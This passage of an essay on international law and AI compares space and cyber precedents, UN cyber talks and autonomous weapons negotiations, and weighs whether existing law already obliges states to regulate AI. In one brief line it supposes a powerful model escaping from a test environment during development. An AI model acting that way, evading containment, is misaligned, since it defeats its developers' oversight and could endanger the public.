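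Lawyers can fill some gaps by analogy, as early space lawyers did with the freedom of the seas, but choosing the analogy is difficult. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, collected 55 analogies for AI in his 2023 report *AI is Like…* and warned against using them in law without careful thought. An AI agent's user seems responsible if the agent is like a tool, but its keeper might be liable without fault if it is more like a dangerous animal. A court can choose between these analogies once a dispute reaches it, but states that want to know their duties in advance need to agree on an answer.

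The blackout at least leaves a victim who can complain, but other dangers arise while a company is still building a system, for instance if thieves steal a powerful model or it escapes from a test environment. Few if any existing rules specifically govern this stage. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm come closest, since they call for prior authorisation and risk assessment of hazardous activities. But the Commission limited them to harm through physical consequences, so it is uncertain whether they apply to software.

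Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty deals with this problem by requiring states to authorise and supervise private space activities before anything goes wrong. A similar rule for AI would need regulators who understand what they are supervising. Von der Dunk already questions whether governments have enough expertise to judge the largest private space operators.

Chesterman considers the divide between public and private power perhaps the most important in AI governance. He notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The companies that control the technology have few direct duties under international law. In its 2024 resolution on civilian AI, the General Assembly only "encourages the private sector to adhere" to the law that applies to it.

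His account supports the demand for new rules but gives little reason to expect them soon. He writes that most governments outside the European Union have been wary of regulating AI because they fear losing a competitive advantage. He also sees no political appetite for an AI agency as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Council of Europe did adopt a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024, but its drafters deliberately kept the principles very general.

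### Does existing law require new rules?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) combine the two positions in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that existing international law already obliges states to regulate AI because some experts believe AI could cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues begin their argument with the precautionary principle, which governments endorsed in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They contend that this is now a general principle of international law and, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, that it extends beyond the environment. In their view, it also requires states to act rather than merely permitting them to. In a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, an international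 tribunal treated precaution as part of due diligence where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

Druzin and colleagues also draw on the right to life. States must not take life arbitrarily, and they must protect people from others, including private companies. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to license and supervise dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must also license and supervise AI developers. If they are right, the duty begins during development and covers private companies, which would close two of the largest gaps in general law.

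The precautionary principle has uneven legal support. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scholars dispute its meaning and its reach beyond the environment. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The seabed tribunal referred only to a "trend" towards custom. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might help to interpret a treaty but refused to reverse the burden of proof. That refusal is a problem because Druzin and colleagues suggest that AI developers should have to show that their products are safe.

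The human rights cases mostly concern known hazards, such as a waste site near homes. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a 2022 case about islanders threatened by rising seas, to show that a threat need not be imminent. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had 10 to 15 years in which to act. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to act on AI, although many of the experts who fear AI expect much less time.

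Critics also object that regulators would give up benefits that are certain to prevent harm that is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Their reply is reasonable as a policy argument, but it does not establish a legal duty to take precautions.

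The argument probably supports a modest obligation to assess serious risks from AI and take reasonable measures against them, but it does not establish what those measures are. States have wide discretion in how they protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. A government with a weak AI law could therefore claim to have complied. Anyone who accepts the argument still has a reason to want a treaty in which states agree on what the duty requires.

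### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the best test of whether it is enough to say that existing law applies, because states have affirmed that humanitarian law covers these weapons but have kept discussing new rules. General Assembly resolution 78/241, which affirmed that humanitarian law applies, passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026).

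Supporters of new rules argue that humanitarian law does not specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon that selects its own targets. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has worked on a two-tier draft. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, for example because their users cannot anticipate or limit the effects. The second would allow other autonomous weapons under conditions such as human judgement and control suited to the context, and limits on targets, area and duration. These conditions would add more to existing law than the prohibition would, because no treaty now sets them out for autonomous weapons, while a weapon that can never comply is already unlawful.

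The same convention offers a precedent. In 1995 its parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, although humanitarian law already applied to lasers.

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution called on the convention's parties to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. When the parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

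*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the drafting from a treaty supporter's perspective. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Delegates then argued over whether the protocol should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This brought the dispute over declaratory and constitutive rules into the treaty negotiations. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 on the last morning.

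On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that talks will continue until 2028. Three days after the decision, Guterres told the Security Council that he was repeating his call for urgent negotiations, according to Deeb (2026) in *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*. At the same meeting, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned that AI systems that help commanders choose targets could lead to large-scale violations of humanitarian law.

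The votes show that most states do not think the application of humanitarian law makes new rules unnecessary. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a binding text. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could write a treaty without Russia and the United States, but it would not bind either of them unless they joined or its rules became customary international law.

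## Where the two sides part, and what the space and cyber records show

Supporters of existing law and advocates of new rules disagree about whether AI is enough like space or cyberspace for the precedents to help. They also disagree about whether states that accept that existing law applies will then agree on what it requires, and whether agreeing that it applies delays new rules or helps states develop them.

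### A place, a set of technologies and a capability

No state has territory in outer space, so rules that depend on territory have little to apply to there. In the 1950s, a lawyer could seriously ask what law governed a satellite.

Cyberspace is not a place, although its name suggests one. Akande and colleagues trace the word to the architect Carsten Hoff and the artist Susanne Ussing, who used it in the 1960s for installations in physical rooms. The novelist William Gibson applied it to computers in the 1980s and later called it "evocative and essentially meaningless". Early internet activists then treated cyberspace as a separate jurisdiction, although the machines and their users were all in some state's territory.

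Hospitals, banks and armies all use AI, and each of those fields already has its own law. Supporters of existing law therefore expect each field's rules to apply to AI used there, and expect few rules to fail merely because a machine was involved. A state that sends a drone into foreign airspace without permission violates that airspace, even if AI is steering the drone. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar argument about the internet in 1996. He said that a course on "the law of the horse" would collect cases about horse sales and people kicked by horses, and would teach students less than a course on general rules.

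The same feature makes Article III a poor model for AI. The article attaches a duty to activities in a particular place. States have never agreed on the altitude at which space begins, but nobody doubts that an orbiting satellite is in space. A similar clause on "the development and use of AI" would cover more of what governments do each year, as they put AI into tax offices, border posts and weapons. Eventually it would amount to little more than a statement that states must obey the law. Article III also came with Article II, which removed the inherited rule that states most feared in space, the one that let them acquire territory. It is hard to name an inherited rule that AI makes dangerous in the same way.

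Advocates of new rules expect the trouble to come from the capability itself, whatever field it is used in, and the UN's division of work gives them some support. At a UN cyber meeting in July 2026, France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that said AI makes hacking faster and easier, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of summaries by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Delegations also asked the meeting not to duplicate UN talks on AI governance. Neither the cyber diplomats, who treat AI as a hacking tool, nor the weapons diplomats, who treat it as a weapon, deal with the building of general-purpose systems.

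A real dispute would be the best test. If a state accused of breaking an existing rule through the conduct of an AI system contests only the facts, the rule has carried over to AI. If the state argues that the rule presupposes a human decision, and other states accept that argument, the advocates of new rules were right about that rule. States' objections to the UN texts on military AI were too general to settle the question.

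### How the cyber talks went after 2015

Supporters of existing law predict that discussion and practice will gradually narrow disagreement over what the law requires. Opponents reply that states that benefit from ambiguity have no reason to give it up. The cyber talks have tested both predictions for eleven years.

The fifth group of experts worked on a draft that referred explicitly to self-defence, humanitarian law and countermeasures (normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop a breach). The group gave up in June 2017. *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* (Henriksen 2019) reports that Cuba, and apparently China and Russia, rejected the draft. The Cuban expert objected to equating malicious use of computers with an armed attack, and said the result would be a "Law of the Jungle" that favoured the most powerful states.

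Henriksen finds the objection to self-defence difficult to accept, because the 2015 group had agreed that the UN Charter applies in its entirety and self-defence is part of the Charter. He is right as a matter of law, but the episode shows that governments can accept a general statement and then reject one of its most direct consequences. The objection to humanitarian law was less surprising, since the 2015 group had avoided the term. The International Committee of the Red Cross replied to that objection in November 2017 that applying humanitarian law to cyber operations does not condone cyber warfare.

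Henriksen attributes the failure mostly to strategy and ideology. The United States was the strongest cyber power and wanted no new limits on its capabilities. Russia wanted something like an arms control agreement, which might have reduced the American lead, and China may have thought it useful to wait. Henriksen expected states to turn to regional agreements and doubted that serious global efforts would resume soon.

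He was too pessimistic, at least about the talks. In March 2021 an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join, reaffirmed by consensus that international law applies. A sixth expert group reported a few months later. According to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), the group noted for the first time that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and called for more study of how and when the law's principles apply. The mention of humanitarian law had helped to block the 2017 draft, but a consensus report now included it, with a qualification.

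Governments have moved less on sovereignty. They all agree that states are sovereign, but they disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a state breaks by entering foreign networks without force or coercion. Suppose an intelligence service secretly copies files from a foreign ministry's server and damages nothing. The African Union's common position of 2024 treats any such unauthorised access as unlawful, and France takes a similarly strict view. Germany excludes negligible effects, so it might find no violation. The United Kingdom does not recognise sovereignty as a separate rule, so it would not consider the operation a breach of sovereignty.

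States also still disagree about due diligence. Estonia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regard it as a binding duty in cyberspace, while Argentina, Israel and the United Kingdom dispute this. For AI, this is probably the more important of the two disputes, as the blackout example suggests.

Governments have at least made their disagreements easier to see. By 2025 more than thirty states had published national positions on how international law applies in cyberspace. The African Union, with 55 members, and the European Union, with 27, adopted common positions in 2024, so roughly half of the UN's members have now taken a view. *Applicability of international law*, a collection kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, includes some frank admissions, such as Denmark's in 2023 that the law remained unclear partly because there was so little state practice.

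### The 2025 report and the permanent mechanism

Gronke and Steinbrecher describe two main camps in a second open-ended working group, which met from 2021 to 2025. Australia, the European Union, Israel, Japan and South Korea were among those that thought existing law was sufficient. Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and Syria wanted new binding rules. Brazil and the Philippines said the two approaches were compatible, because discussing existing law could lead to new rules later. Seventeen states from several regions issued a joint statement on humanitarian law, while Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia remained cautious about applying it.

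The group adopted its final report on 11 July 2025, according to CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report*. Global Partners Digital, an advocacy group wary of a cyber treaty, reports in *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) that the chair removed earlier consensus language reaffirming that international law applies. It says the chair also cut a reference to a Red Cross conference resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in war. It called the removal extremely worrying. The Stimson Center, a think tank, also says the text shrank greatly over three revisions. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, is more neutral and says only that the report reflects the discussions on international law.

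Omitting the sentence does not undo the General Assembly's earlier endorsements. But if the advocacy group's account is right, written consensus on the basic statement was harder to reach in 2025 than in 2013.

The working group's successor is a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. An early draft of the 2025 report gave it a dedicated group on international law, but a later draft dropped that group. Global Partners Digital reports that European states and the United States feared the group would become a place to propose a treaty. Some states, particularly in Africa, replied that discussion would not commit anyone to an outcome. The governments most in favor of relying on existing law thus helped remove the forum where states could have worked out what that law requires.

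The Global Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July. Delegates discussed international law on the third day. The mechanism has two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries to protect it. UNIDIR also records that some states objected to accrediting outside organisations, and that some, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, questioned how the chair had chosen the groups' leaders. In mid-November the chair was still circulating guiding questions for the thematic groups.

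The supporters of existing law were right about humanitarian law, on which states slowly moved closer together, but so far they haven't been right about sovereignty or due diligence. A treaty would not necessarily have done better, because a government that refuses to mention self-defence in a non-binding report is unlikely to accept it in a binding treaty. The mechanism is reviewed every five years. If its members agree by the first review on when an intrusion violates sovereignty, the case for gradual clarification will look much stronger, but if they don't, it will be hard to argue that they only needed more time.

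### Earth's law in orbit

Article III has caused far less diplomatic argument, but critics say it applies law made for Earth to space without specifying how that law fits there. China in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021 each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile. The UN Charter prohibits force against other states, so it does not obviously prohibit these strikes, even though the debris can endanger everyone's spacecraft. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty is more relevant because it requires due regard for other states' interests and consultation before potentially harmful activities. But it sets no limit on debris, and no international court has ruled on any of the strikes.

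Humanitarian law raises a harder problem. Before an attack, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. If the target is a satellite that carries both an army's messages and a hospital's, the commander would have to estimate the harm from cutting the hospital's connection, and perhaps also from fragments that might hit another satellite in twenty years. Article III confirms that the duty applies in space but gives no method for making the estimate.

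Independent experts tried to supply such detail in the *Woomera Manual*, a counterpart to the *Tallinn Manuals* for military space operations. It was published in 2024, 57 years after the treaty. A list of rules written in 1967 would have become outdated, and the treaty's broad wording covers missions that nobody foresaw then. But that wording left later lawyers to work out what the treaty required, and a similar clause on AI would do the same.

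### Whether the statements delay new rules

People who see statements of applicability as preparation for new rules can point to space law. After the Outer Space Treaty, states concluded the Rescue Agreement on astronauts in 1968, the Liability Convention in 1972, the Registration Convention on space objects in 1975 and the Moon Agreement in 1979.

Article III probably had little to do with the later space treaties, even though they came after it. The rescue, liability and registration agreements developed other articles, each about a practical problem, and the UN's space lawyers had started work on rescue and liability in 1962, five years before the Outer Space Treaty. A standing committee and the overlapping interests of the two superpowers also helped.

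The Moon Agreement repeats the duty to act in accordance with international law. It also declares the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and requires its parties to set up an international regime to govern mining once it is about to become feasible. The General Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus, but few states joined. Only 17 parties remained after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024, and China, Russia and the United States have never signed.

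The United States instead relied on its own reading of the 1967 treaty. In 2015 Congress allowed Americans to own resources they extract in space. More than fifty states have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched with seven partners in 2020. The Accords state that extraction is not inherently the national appropriation that Article II forbids. Governments that disliked the new rule could rely on the older, vaguer one, which is some evidence that existing law can delay a treaty.

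Since 1979 the UN has produced principles and guidelines for space but no further space treaty. Article III was in force during the twelve years of treaty-making before then and the 47 years since, so it cannot by itself explain why the UN produced treaties or why it stopped.

In talks on space weapons, the two approaches have blocked each other. The Conference on Disarmament, the main multilateral forum for arms control, has had the issue on its agenda since the early 1980s. China and Russia proposed a treaty in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The United States objected that the draft had no way to verify compliance and did not ban missiles launched at satellites from the ground. In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed the text after arguing that the Council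 should call for a ban on all weapons in space.

Russia raised the subject of new rules for cyberspace at the UN in 1998, fifteen years before the first finding that existing international law applies there. Henriksen writes that the United States resisted new legal constraints from the beginning. Both countries accepted the findings of 2013 and 2015, but neither changed its position on a treaty.

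The findings did give treaty sceptics an argument. Austria said in its 2024 position paper that it saw no need for a new binding instrument for now because all UN members had agreed that international law applies. Among other sceptics, Czechia thought technology would make a treaty obsolete, perhaps before states had ratified it, and Estonia wanted to analyse the existing rules first. By contrast, Russia and Iran said in March 2023 that accountability for peacetime attacks depends on a binding agreement.

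The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is weak evidence that statements lead to treaties. It came nine years after the second cyber finding, but Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* traces its origin to an older dispute. Russia never signed the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which 82 countries have joined. It presented its own draft in 2016, and in 2019 it secured a General Assembly resolution to start drafting a UN treaty. The UN convention covers crimes such as hacking and fraud, and helps police in different countries share electronic evidence. It does not regulate what states may do to one another's networks, which was the subject of the cyber findings.

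The convention is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported on 4 December that 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it, of the 40 required. The United States has not signed. Russia planned to submit the convention to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations. Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, had already called in August for an additional protocol on terrorist uses of new technology, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol.

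The convention shows that states can negotiate a binding cyber treaty after declaring that existing law applies. Evidence that such a declaration delays a treaty, or helps bring one about, would have to include a government that gave up on a treaty, or came to support one, because of the declaration. None of the main powers in the cyber talks changed its position in either way.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which will continue until 2028, may provide a clearer case. Russia's record suggests that states' interests will matter more than any statement that existing law applies. Russia has asked for binding rules on cyber operations and space weapons but opposed them for military AI, even though states have declared that existing law applies in all three fields.
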